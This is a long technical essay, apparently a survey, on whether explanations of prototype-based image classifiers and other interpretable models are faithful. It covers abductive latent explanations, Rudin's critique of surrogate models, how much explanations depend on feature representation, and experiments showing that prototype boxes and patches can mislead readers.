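Everything in the explanation of image 1 is true. The network computed an activation of 8 for the royal's beak, and that prototype contributed 80 of the 115 points. The mistake is treating the beak as enough to determine the class. Listing more evidence for the royal penguin would not fix this, because the royal's score is identical in the two images. The head compares scores, so an explanation of its decision also has to put an upper limit on the emperor's score.

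### Facts that guarantee the class

Soria and colleagues therefore propose abductive latent explanations. Each explanation is a set of facts about an image and the network's prototypes, chosen so that the network must assign the same class to every image for which those facts hold. "Latent" refers to the network's internal vectors. Earlier work built such guarantees from pixels, but finding them is extremely slow for large networks, and a list of pixels means little to most people.

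The complete list of facts always guarantees the class, so the aim is to find a short one. The simplest method is called top-k, because it lists the k highest activations and increases k until the list is long enough:

1. Add the prototype with the highest activation not yet on the list, and record its value.
2. Allow every unlisted activation to take any value from 0 to the lowest value on the list. It cannot be higher, because the list runs in descending order.
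3. For each rival class, choose the values within these limits that favour the rival most. If the predicted class still wins every time, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The third step is quick because the head is linear. If aⱼ is the activation of prototype j, the rival's lead over the predicted class is

Σⱼ (wⱼ,rival − wⱼ,predicted) aⱼ

In the worst case, each unlisted activation is at its upper limit if its weight is larger for the rival class than for the predicted class, and at 0 if its weight is smaller.

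For image 1, the list starts with the royal's beak at 8, so the other four activations can be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crests' activation is 0 and the other three are 8. The emperor then scores 216 and the royal 120, so the beak does not guarantee the class.

The next fact is that the activation of the emperor's neck patch is 3, so the three unlisted activations can now be at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor's score is 10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 81 and the royal's is 5 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 95, so these two facts are enough to guarantee that the royal penguin wins.

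The neck patch completes the guarantee, although it is evidence for the wrong species. It adds 30 points to the emperor penguin's score and none to the royal's. The explanation includes it because it shows that this evidence is weak and that no unlisted evidence is stronger. A list of reasons in favour of the royal penguin would have omitted it.

Soria and colleagues applied the method to ProtoPNets trained on seven image datasets. Explaining a prediction took an average of 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars, 77.7 for pets and 239.3 for the birds in CUB-200. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones, with averages of 352 and 217 on the birds. This is probably because a wrongly predicted class usually scores only slightly higher than another class, so the limits must be very tight to rule the other class out.

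Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading, because the average number of prototypes needed exceeded ten on every dataset except the digits. But a few images with very long lists can raise an average substantially, so an average above ten does not establish that nearly all images needed more than ten. For correctly classified cars the average was only 12.3, so many of those images may have needed ten prototypes or fewer.

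### Why some networks need fewer prototypes

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks. Three of the networks had similar accuracy on the bird photographs but needed very different numbers of prototypes with the top-k method. The value after ± shows how much the number of prototypes varied between images.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Share of the network's prototypes |
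|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | about 16% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | 30.5% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | 2.3% |

The spread for PIP-Net is twice its average. Since the number can't fall below zero, most images must have needed only a few prototypes while some needed far more. ProtoPNet's average also differs from the 239 in the earlier experiment, despite the same architecture and dataset and almost the same accuracy. The count therefore depends on the particular trained network as well as its design.

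ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, so it has only about 200 for the 200 species. Sharing also removes some duplication. Elhadri and colleagues point out that many prototypes are redundant when every class has its own fixed set, because one body part may distinguish a whole group of species from the rest. ProtoPool needed fewer prototypes than the other two networks because it has fewer in total, but it needed a larger share of them than either of the others.

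In PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced in 2023, each position in the patch vector stands for one prototype, and the network stores no prototype vectors. A softmax function makes the numbers in each patch vector positive with a sum of 1, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype cannot strongly match another. A prototype's presence score is its highest value over all patches and lies between 0 and 1.

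PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors, so it has none to project. Its explanations illustrate each prototype with the training patches that score highest for it. The head uses the prototype's presence score but not these patches, so PIP-Net lacks the exact match between picture and vector that projection provides.

The weights in PIP-Net's head are all zero or positive, and training drives most of them to zero. In one version that Nauta and colleagues trained on CUB-200, 99.3% of the weights were zero and 495 prototypes had at least one weight above zero. On average, an image contained 10 of these prototypes, and 4 of them were relevant to the predicted species.

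Such a sparse head makes a guarantee easier because an unlisted prototype with zero weight for both classes cannot affect the comparison between them. Suppose the predicted class leads a rival by 5 points, and 1,900 unlisted activations can each range from 0 to 1. If each prototype's weight is 0.01 higher for the rival than for the predicted class, together they could shift the comparison by 19 points and reverse the decision. If only three of them have any weight for either class, and each has a weight of 1 for the rival, they could add at most 3 points to the rival's score, so the decision would stand.

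Zero weights are only part of the reason. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained the same three kinds of network on CUB-200. Their ProtoPNet began its last stage with weights of 0 for other species instead of −0.5, and its head ended up as sparse as PIP-Net's, with 99.3% of the weights at zero. But on average, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's prototypes had a similarity score more than a tenth of the highest score in the image, compared with 168 for ProtoPool and 68 for PIP-Net.

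In the top-k method, no unlisted activation can be higher than the lowest listed one. This limit drops quickly as the list grows in PIP-Net, because a few activations are high and the rest are close to zero. In ProtoPNet, hundreds of activations have middling values, so the limit drops slowly.

Soria and colleagues also tested a method that directly uses PIP-Net's zero weights. It first lists every prototype with a positive weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. It then assumes that any unlisted presence score could be as high as 1, and adds facts until no rival class can win. For 37 breeds of cats and dogs, this took 30 prototypes on average, compared with 131 for top-k. For 102 kinds of flower, the averages were 103 and 135. For the 200 bird species, it needed 28.1% of the prototypes, about twelve times as many as top-k. Knowing the predicted class's score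 exactly seems to help less when there are more rivals.

Schlinge and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's decisions as a complex and sensitive interplay of many prototypes. They base this partly on a drop in accuracy on the birds, from 70.2% to 69.1%, when they removed prototypes, often patches of background, that had no clear link to one species. This drop is weak evidence because accuracy varied by more than a percentage point between training runs. The number of active prototypes supports their description better.

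ProtoTree can keep the list short by using a different head, a decision tree in which each step tests whether one prototype is present. In a comparison by Nauta and colleagues, it had an accuracy of 82.2% on the birds and used an average of 8.3 prototypes per prediction. If the program follows a single path through the tree, the tests on that path determine the class, as they do in a shapelet tree. In some of those tests the prototype is absent, so the explanation again has to include what the network did not find.

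### Why the counts may be too high

The definition of an abductive latent explanation covers all possible images, but the top-k method checks all combinations of activations within the limits, including many that no image could produce. If the predicted class scores highest for every combination, it also does so for every image, so a list that passes the check guarantees the class. However, a list that guarantees the class can still fail the check if only impossible combinations change the decision. The method would then keep adding prototypes that the guarantee did not need.

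The check can allow for combinations of scores that are impossible in PIP-Net. The scores in each patch add up to 1, so in an image with 49 patches, the presence scores of all the prototypes together cannot exceed 49. But if the lowest score on the list is 0.5 and 700 prototypes are unlisted, the check allows for all 700 scoring 0.5 at once, a total of 350.

The triangle inequality constrains ProtoPNet's activations. If a patch vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second prototype, so it cannot closely match both. Soria and colleagues used this constraint in another method, which builds explanations from similarities between particular patches and particular prototypes. A ProtoPNet for 200 species has 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 patch-prototype pairs.

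For correctly classified birds, the method needed 671 prototype-patch pairs on average. The top-k method needed 217 prototypes, which Soria and colleagues convert to about 10,600 pairs by counting each prototype once for every patch. By that count, ruling out some of the impossible combinations made the explanations about sixteen times smaller. This may exaggerate the gain, because a prototype's activation is a single number but is counted once for every patch. The rule did not help with misclassified birds, for which the method needed all 98,000 pairs.

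The top-k method can also lengthen the list because it adds prototypes in order of activation, regardless of their weights. A prototype with a high activation but no weight for either of the two leading classes still goes on the list before a less active one that could determine which of those classes the model predicts.

The second penguin image is similarly limited, because Soria and colleagues give its activations but no photograph that produces them. The example proves that the head would reverse its decision for those values, but not that the backbone would ever produce them. To show that ten prototypes are too few in practice, one would need two images that share those ten activations, have no higher activation elsewhere, and that the model classifies differently. Tests that alter the input and rerun the network apply a different standard, because they check only the images someone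 has tried.

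## Does the feature representation define what the model sees?

A short list of prototypes can guarantee a ProtoPNet's decision only because the head receives nothing but the prototype activations. If the head also received the photograph, even a full list of activations would not guarantee the class. Designers who call their classifiers' explanations faithful rely on the same restriction on the head's input.

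Their argument starts from the form f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ computes the features and h is the head. If φ(x) = φ(x′) for two inputs x and x′, the head performs the same calculation on both, so f(x) = f(x′). A difference between two inputs can therefore affect the decision only by changing at least one feature value. The feature values and the head's formula are everything the head used, so they are enough to recompute the output.

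### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that provide their own explanations, which are "faithful to what the model actually computes". Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, says the same of its prototypes and weighted similarities.

Many post hoc methods fit a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original. Rudin argues that if the surrogate matched the original everywhere, people could use it and discard the original. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

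A surrogate that predicts the original model's outputs well may still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the scores from race even if COMPAS did not use race as an input. Rudin argues that the surrogate could not reveal COMPAS's formula, which she doesn't claim to know.

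*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) gives an idea of how large a surrogate's errors can be. On three credit datasets, each explanation gave conditions meant to account for a positive prediction, so the model should also have predicted positive for every other case that met them. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%, which is the share of cases the model predicted negative even though they met the conditions, out of all its negative predictions. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had no false positives, which was inevitable because a rule that the model applies can't conflict with its predictions.

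### An exact account of a linear head

Rudin reproduces a scoring system that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A computer chose its features and points from data.

| Feature (1 if true, 0 if false) | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
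| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. The total of 2 corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. At age 30, the same person would have a total of 1 and a risk of 50%.

The seriousness of the person's latest crime is not one of the scoring system's five features, so it cannot change the predicted risk. COMPAS also ignores it, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a scoring system, they could see at once that it was left out. Race is not a feature either, so two people with the same values for the five features get the same predicted risk whatever their race. Predicted risk may still be related to race, however, because arrests and age may correlate with it.

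In general, a linear head computes

score = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x)

and the contribution of feature i is its weight times its value, wᵢφᵢ(x). The contributions and the constant w₀ add up to the score exactly. The weights also predict the effect of a change: raising feature i by 2 raises the score by 2wᵢ.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a language model with eight billion parameters. A layer just before the head represents the text partly through named concepts. The score for each possible output word is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a residual that no concept accounts for. Madsen and colleagues require that the concepts take part in computing the output and that their contributions predict the effect of altering a concept. An additive layer meets both requirements exactly. They also require developers to report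 the residual. Without it, the explanation would omit something the head received, and the argument from f(x) = h(φ(x)) would fail.

A contribution is always relative to a feature value of zero, which may be an arbitrary reference point. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with two equivalent models that code gender in opposite ways. If a score is 3 + 2m, where m is 1 for men and 0 for women, a man's gender contributes 2. The same score can be written as 5 − 2w, where w is 1 for women and 0 for men, but then a man's gender contributes nothing. A shapelet distance of zero means a perfect match, so the distance's contribution is the difference between the actual score and the score a perfect match would have given.

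When the head is not linear, the feature values and the head's formula still determine the output, but they may not determine how to divide the credit among the features. Sarpong and Commey consider a head that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Standard methods give each feature half the credit when the reference point is (0, 0). When it is (1, 0), they give all the credit to the second feature, the only one that differs from the reference point. Each answer is correct for its reference point.

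### Faithfulness by definition

Fauvel, Masson and Fromont (2020), in *A Performance-Explainability Framework to Benchmark Machine Learning Methods*, based a rating on this argument. They call an explanation extracted directly from the original model "faithful by definition" and rate its faithfulness "perfect", but rate it "imperfect" if the explanation depends on a surrogate. They did not test faithfulness, so the rating depends only on the type of method.

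They applied it to three classifiers for time series with several variables. One stretches the time axis to align each series with the training series, then gives it the label of the most similar one. This classifier received the "perfect" rating. The other two, a deep network and a method called WEASEL+MUSE, relied on SHAP for their explanations and were rated "imperfect".

Yet WEASEL+MUSE has the form h(φ(x)). It turns a series into counts of short strings of symbols, and a logistic regression decides from those counts. In *XEM*, Fauvel, Fromont and colleagues (2020) reject such features as explanations because the strings are hard to understand and people can't trace them back to the regions of the series that mattered. They also reject a forest of decision trees built on randomly chosen shapelets, because nobody can read off which shapelets were important. So these defenders of explanation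 by design require more than a head that receives only features. People must also be able to understand the features and the head, and the argument doesn't show that they can.

The "perfect" rating is also too high. The nearest-neighbour classifier's explanation ranks variables and time points by their distance from the most similar training series. The classifier does compute these distances, but the label also depended on every other training series being farther away, and the ranking omits those distances.

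The "imperfect" rating is too harsh for SHAP in some cases. For a linear head, the interventional version gives feature i a score of wᵢ(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ), where zᵢ is the feature's value and z̄ᵢ its average in the data. This is the weight times the value, with the value measured from the average instead of from zero. For the fruit sorter that decides by colour, it gives the same score of 0.5 found earlier. A post hoc method can therefore give an exact account of a model's own features. Fauvel and colleagues, however, used SHAP to score the variables and time points of the raw series, for which the model has no such simple formula.

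### Where the argument stops

Under this argument, the head can still ignore some features, as the fruit sorter that decides by colour ignores length. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained head uses the features that separate the classes.

The argument also covers only what happens after the extractor has finished. If a yellow lamp over the conveyor belt makes the colour feature 1 for limes too, "The head chose the lemon chute because the colour feature was 1" remains true, but it doesn't explain why a green lime produced a 1. A clerk can check each value in the scoring system against a criminal record, but ProtoPNet's values are computed by a deep network, and most of what is hard to understand about the classifier happens in that network.

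Rudin raises a similar objection to saliency maps, which may show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Similarly, a prototype's activation doesn't show which properties of the patch produced the match, and readers may infer the wrong ones from the displayed picture.

The argument also doesn't justify the name that a person gives a feature. Madsen and colleagues treat the accuracy of the description as a separate requirement, which they call semantic faithfulness. The description has to be true of the number it describes. If a "sports" feature also carried information about gender, its weight would still predict exactly what happened when someone changed the feature, but the name would be incomplete.

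Without these additions, the argument would also justify explanations that tell the reader very little. An ordinary image classifier usually ends in a linear head that receives a few hundred or a few thousand unnamed numbers. Those numbers and their weights determine the decision as completely as ProtoPNet's activations do, but few people would accept a printout of them as an explanation. If the extractor computed the final score and the head only copied it, the explanation "The score for lemon was 0.9, and the head used nothing else" would also satisfy every step of the argument.

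How much the account explains therefore depends on how the designer splits the computation between φ and h. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls an explanation "function-based" if a person can use it to work out the output for a given input, which a list of attributions does not allow. The scoring system provides a function-based explanation of the whole computation from criminal record to risk. ProtoPNet provides one for the computation from activations to species, but not from photograph to activations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) makes a more modest case for Rudin's approach, arguing that an interpretable model may still reason badly or unfaithfully, but its transparent computations help people find the spurious steps.

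### One function, several lists of features

Suppose another fruit sorter measures the brightness of the left half of a photograph, a, and of the right half, b. Its head adds them and compares the total with a threshold. An engineer could change the extractor to supply the sum a + b and the difference a − b, and have the head give them weights of 1 and 0. The score would be the same for every photograph. It would also be the same if the extractor supplied b instead of the difference.

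| Features | Weights | Values if a = 3 and b = 1 | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| a + b and a − b | 1 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 0 |
| a + b and b | 1 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 0 |

The head uses two features when the list is a and b, but only one with either of the other lists. It uses b when the other feature is a but not when the other feature is a + b, because the definition of use holds the other features fixed. Raising b while a is fixed raises the total, but raising b while a + b is fixed requires lowering a by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

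So a feature is used or unused only relative to a particular head and the list of features it receives. The function f(x) doesn't determine the list. For any linear head with weights w, one can multiply the feature values z by an invertible matrix A and adjust the weights to match:

wᵀz = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Az)

The rules researchers propose for attributions don't remove this freedom. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists a rule that a feature should get no credit if the function never refers to it. Under this rule, b gets no credit in the table's last row, though it contributes 1 in the first. Another rule requires attributions to stay the same when someone changes a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and adjusts the function to match. This rule covers changes to one feature at a time, but not lists that mix two features.

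### Are the stored features special?

A defender can reply that the program determines which description is true. If it stores a and b and then adds them, the two-feature description is true, and the others are only algebraic rewritings of it. An engineer could confirm this by overwriting the stored value of a and checking that the score changes.

Rudin's objection to ProPublica depends on the idea that an explanation must do more than match a model's outputs. Otherwise, an account of COMPAS based on race would be as good as the real formula whenever it gave the same predictions. For the same reason, Madsen and colleagues require that the concepts take part in the computation.

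This means giving up a common test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if models that make the same decisions must reason in the same way, then a method is unfaithful whenever it explains such models differently. The three versions of the brightness sorter agree on every possible photograph, but reading their weights gives three different explanations, so by that test reading the weights of a linear model is unfaithful.

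Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, attribute conflicts between such tests partly to different views of what an explanation claims about a model. For the sorter, if the claim concerns the numbers the program stores, only one description fits each version. If it concerns how the decision depends on the photograph, all three descriptions agree, since brightening the left half by one unit raises the score by one unit in every version. A technician repairing the program needs the first kind of claim, while a fruit grower asking why a lime went down the wrong chute needs the second.

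The reply is strongest when the extractor processes each feature separately in a way the head could not undo. A shapelet classifier finds the smallest distance for each shapelet, and ProtoPNet finds the highest similarity for each prototype. A program would ordinarily have to compute two such values before taking their sum and difference, so the original list is a real stage in the calculation.

The reply is weaker when the extractor ends by taking weighted sums of its internal numbers. An engineer could then change the weights to produce a + b and a − b directly, without adding a step or changing the network's behaviour. Whether such a network stores a and b or a + b and a − b may be an accident of training. Storage also doesn't single out one stage, because the original brightness sorter stores a + b too, after its head computes it.

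### Features supplied by the explainer

Many post hoc explanations describe a model using features it never computes. LIME scores patches of an image, which *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) calls superpixels, but the network receives pixels and has no list of patches. *bLIMEy* (2019) distinguishes these interpretable features from both the raw data and the numbers inside the model.

Sokol and Flach (2024) say in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* that a person usually chooses these features and builds them into the explainer, and that this choice determines what question the explanation answers. One of their examples shows that the designers' argument does not apply to such features. A network gave a photograph an 84% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Sokol and Flach divided the photograph into 11 patches and hid all but one. The probability was still 78% when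 they filled each hidden patch with its own average colour, but it was 56% with random colours and 15% with black.

The list of features was the same all three times, with one patch present and ten absent. If the output depended only on that list, the probabilities would have been the same too. The average colours left a blurred version of the dog, and the random colours preserved the outlines of the patches, so the network received information that was not in the list.

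The same problem affects tabular data. When LIME explains a prediction about a food product, it may record only whether another food's sugar content falls in the same range as the product's, say 40 to 80 grams per 100 grams. A food with no sugar and one made entirely of sugar both fall outside that range, so they have the same feature value, but a model that receives the exact amount can treat them differently.

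In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed and changed how they represented age when computing the explanation. With exact ages, age was the most important feature for one person, with a score of 0.99. When they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and used the median age in each, its score fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. Hwang and colleagues warn that a lender could change the representation to hide a decision based on age, without retraining the model.

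Some supplied representations lose no information, and these are a harder test of the argument. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, take a network M trained on ordinary time series and explain it in terms of frequencies. A Fourier transform F converts a series into frequencies, and its inverse F⁻¹ converts them back. They define a new model that receives the frequencies z:

M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z))

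This model turns the frequencies back into a series and gives it to the original network, so M(x) = M′(F(x)) for every series, which has the form h(φ(x)). Two series with the same transform are the same series, so they must get the same output. Every step of the designers' argument therefore holds, although the original network need not compute any frequencies. Writing a model as h(φ(x)) therefore does not establish that the features belong to the model, which would require the model to compute φ(x) on the way to its decision.

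Frequencies can still give a better explanation of what affects the output. Rezaei and Liu trained a network on FordA, a set of engine recordings, and explained it with DeepLIFT, a post hoc method that compares an input with a baseline. They set every value with a non-negligible score to zero and counted how often the label changed. The label changed for 52% of recordings when the values were points in time and for 97% when they were frequencies. The frequency explanations were also more concentrated, scoring 0.92 against 0.58 on a scale where 1 means a single value receives all the importance.

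The two percentages come from very different changes to the recordings, since removing one frequency alters every point in time. The lower figure may also be weak evidence about the explanations themselves. Eight of the nine methods that Rezaei and Liu tested scored between 51% and 57% on points in time, and FordA has only two classes, so perhaps nearly all the edited recordings received the same label. The result still supports the claim that removing certain frequencies changes this network's decisions. Showing that the network itself computes those frequencies would require finding them among its internal values and changing them there.

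## Do prototype pictures show what the similarity score responds to?

A prototype explanation shows a boxed patch of a new photograph beside a boxed patch of a training photograph, with a similarity score for the pair. The score is exactly the number that the classification head receives. ProtoPNet's design doesn't guarantee that the patches scored highly because they look alike, or that the score came from the pixels inside the two boxes, though most readers will conclude both. The network compares vectors, so resemblance explains a high score only if patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. The boxes show where the score came from only if they enclose the pixels that determined those vectors.

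### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if two patches look similar to a person exactly when the network scores them as similar. They trained ProtoPNets with three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19) on the CUB-200 bird photographs and looked for exceptions.

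One experiment starts with a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matches the bird's head. A program then adds faint noise to the photograph to increase this quantity:

L = (average similarity at the stomach) − (average similarity at the head)

Both similarities are to the head prototype. The program takes 40 small steps and can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. It alters only the regions around the head and stomach.

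In the published examples, the best match for the head prototype moved to a part of the bird that looks nothing like a head, while the network still classified the species correctly. To measure how often matches can be moved, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move the matches of the five most active prototypes in each. They succeeded with at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs for ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34. This was a lenient test, since moving one of the five matches was enough and it could move to any other part of the photograph.

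The explanation of an altered photograph is correct that the stomach's vector is close to the prototype's, but this doesn't mean that the stomach looks like a head. ProtoPNet measures distance only after the backbone has transformed both patches, and the backbone can give similar vectors to patches that look different. Shapelets don't have this problem when the classifier uses a distance, because the distance compares the drawn curve directly with the series, so a very small distance means that the two curves look alike.

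Such noise doesn't occur by accident, and nearly all image networks are vulnerable to it, so Hoffmann and colleagues do not find this result very surprising. They also tried the usual remedy, adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training photographs. For ResNet-18, the success rate fell to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3%. For ResNet-34, the success rate fell to 27.0%, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 58.8%. This training rewards only correct classification, so a method that directly rewarded stable matches might reduce accuracy less.

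### A cue that the pictures do not reveal

In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which patches look alike but score differently. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random, saved all photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, and left the rest unchanged. JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves artefacts that people can barely see.

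After training on this mixture, they compared each prototype's score on test photographs of the species whose training photographs had been compressed, with and without the compression. In the published examples, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply when the compression artefacts were absent. The highest-scoring prototypes also generally differed between the compressed photograph and the original.

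| Backbone | Accuracy after ordinary training | Trained on the mixture, tested on the mixture | Trained on the mixture, tested without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Compression made the task easier, presumably because the artefacts revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. Removing the compression affected only the 100 compressed species. If ResNet-18's accuracy on the other species stayed near 80%, its accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen to about 9%.

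The networks therefore used the compression, but the explanations did not reveal this. They would show a compressed wing beside another compressed wing, and a reader would naturally attribute the similarity to the wing's shape or colour. This is more worrying than the noise experiment because such a cue can easily enter a dataset by accident, as differences between X-ray machines did in the COVID-19 images.

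Compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, largely solved the problem. ResNet-18 then scored 76.3% on the original test photographs and 74.7% on the mixture, and its similarity scores changed much less erratically. But designers have to suspect a cue before they can randomise it, and the prototype pictures would not have led them to suspect compression.

### Birds explained by parts of cars

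Projection, the step that replaces each prototype with the vector of a real training patch, does not make the patch informative. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed this with ProtoViT, a prototype network with a transformer backbone. They replaced the prototypes in trained bird classifiers with vectors from photographs of cars. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in the most accurate classifier and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest.

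The altered classifiers' explanations match, for example, a bird's eye to a headlight. Each prototype is still the exact vector of a real patch, and the similarity scores still determine the decision. The problem is obvious only because the patches show cars. With equally uninformative patches of birds, the explanations would have looked sensible.

Baniecki and Biecek attribute this danger to confirmation bias. When people see two patches side by side, they look for something the patches share and assume that the network responded to it. Baniecki and Biecek suggest such readings even for the cars, where one prototype seems to match black wings to black car doors and another orange feathers to orange paint, but they warn that these readings are only a biased approximation of what the model has learned.

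The experiment shows that a network can have high accuracy and prototypes from real patches, yet still give explanations from which people learn almost nothing about birds. The altered classifier is a different model, so this result does not establish that the original bird prototypes were misleading.

### From a grid of scores to a box

Even if similar vectors always came from similar-looking patches, the explanation could display the wrong patch. ProtoPNet draws its boxes in three steps:

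1. It takes the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores for one prototype.
2. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, by interpolating smoothly between the scores. The result is a heat map.
3. It keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them.

The same steps produce the picture of the prototype from the training photograph that supplied its vector. The similarity scores are part of an explanation by design, but the heat map and the box come from a separate procedure. The head receives neither, so they play no part in the decision.

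Enlarging the grid treats each score as coming from the corresponding 32-pixel-wide square of the photograph. In a deep network, the score can depend on a much larger area. A filter in the first layer might cover 3 by 3 pixels. If a filter in the next layer covers 3 by 3 of the resulting values, it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and one more such layer increases this to 7 by 7. Layers that skip positions make the area grow faster. A value's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it.

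For the ResNet-50 backbone, the receptive field is 427 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that most backbones in earlier prototype networks had an average receptive field covering the whole image, and the lowest average was about 70%, for VGG-19. They ask whether it is fair to present about 5% of the image as the source of a score that can depend on every pixel.

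A similarity score's position in the grid need not match the position of the part of the image that produced it. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a two-layer network. The input is a 3 by 3 image with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The first layer shifts everything one place down and to the right, which puts the 1 in the centre. The second layer repeats the shift and keeps only the four corner values. The output is a 2 by 2 grid with the 1 at the bottom right. Enlarging this grid produces a heat map that highlights the bottom right of the image, although the only pixel that mattered was at the top left.

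A trained backbone is unlikely to move everything across the image in this way. The proof shows only that the architecture allows it. Similarly, a receptive field includes every pixel that could matter but does not show how much each one does. Finding out how misleading the boxes are in practice requires changing pixels in the images given to trained networks.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

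Sacha and colleagues tested whether pixels outside a prototype's box affect its activation. They took the most active prototype in each CUB-200 test photograph, drew a box around the top 10% of its heat map, and used a program to alter only the pixels outside the box, making the prototype's activation as low as possible. If the activation depended only on pixels inside the box, these changes could not lower it.

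In ordinary ProtoPNets, the similarity score fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. The program could make larger changes than in the head-and-stomach experiment, and it searched for the most damaging ones. The result therefore shows that the surroundings can substantially affect the score, but not how much they affect it in an ordinary photograph.

Sacha and colleagues also reduced the problem by changing the training. In one method, they covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. In another, they ran each photograph through the network twice, blacking out everything outside one prototype's highlighted region the second time, and penalized any difference between the two grids of scores. In the table, the change in the box is the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

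| Training | Fall in activation | Change in the box | Accuracy before alteration | Accuracy after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random covering | 5.0% | 16.7% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Random covering and penalty | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Random covering made the boxes more reliable. It also raised accuracy, a much better result than Hoffmann and colleagues got with adversarial training. But the two remedies address different problems, because a score that depends only on the stomach can still be high for a prototype of a head.

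Among the other networks, the activation fell by 11.2% in ProtoPool and by only 3.4% in TesNet, which measures similarity by projecting patch vectors onto the prototype instead of by distance. In ProtoTree, it fell by 6.5%, but accuracy dropped by about 12 percentage points. Small changes in activation can evidently have a large effect on accuracy when the head is a decision tree.

### Boxes that miss the important pixels

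A box can also include pixels that have little effect on the score. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by deleting the pixels that a heat map ranks as most important, up to 2% of the image in steps of 0.1%, and measuring how much of the similarity score remains. If the heat map is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

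They compared enlarged grids with two methods that attribute the score to individual pixels. SmoothGrads takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, averages it over ten noisy copies of the image, and multiplies it by the pixel's value. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the pixels. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a shorter account of the study, adds random heat maps as a baseline. The table gives the average share of the score that remained for patches in test images, using a ResNet-50 backbone.

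| Network and images | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 84% | 71% | 97% |

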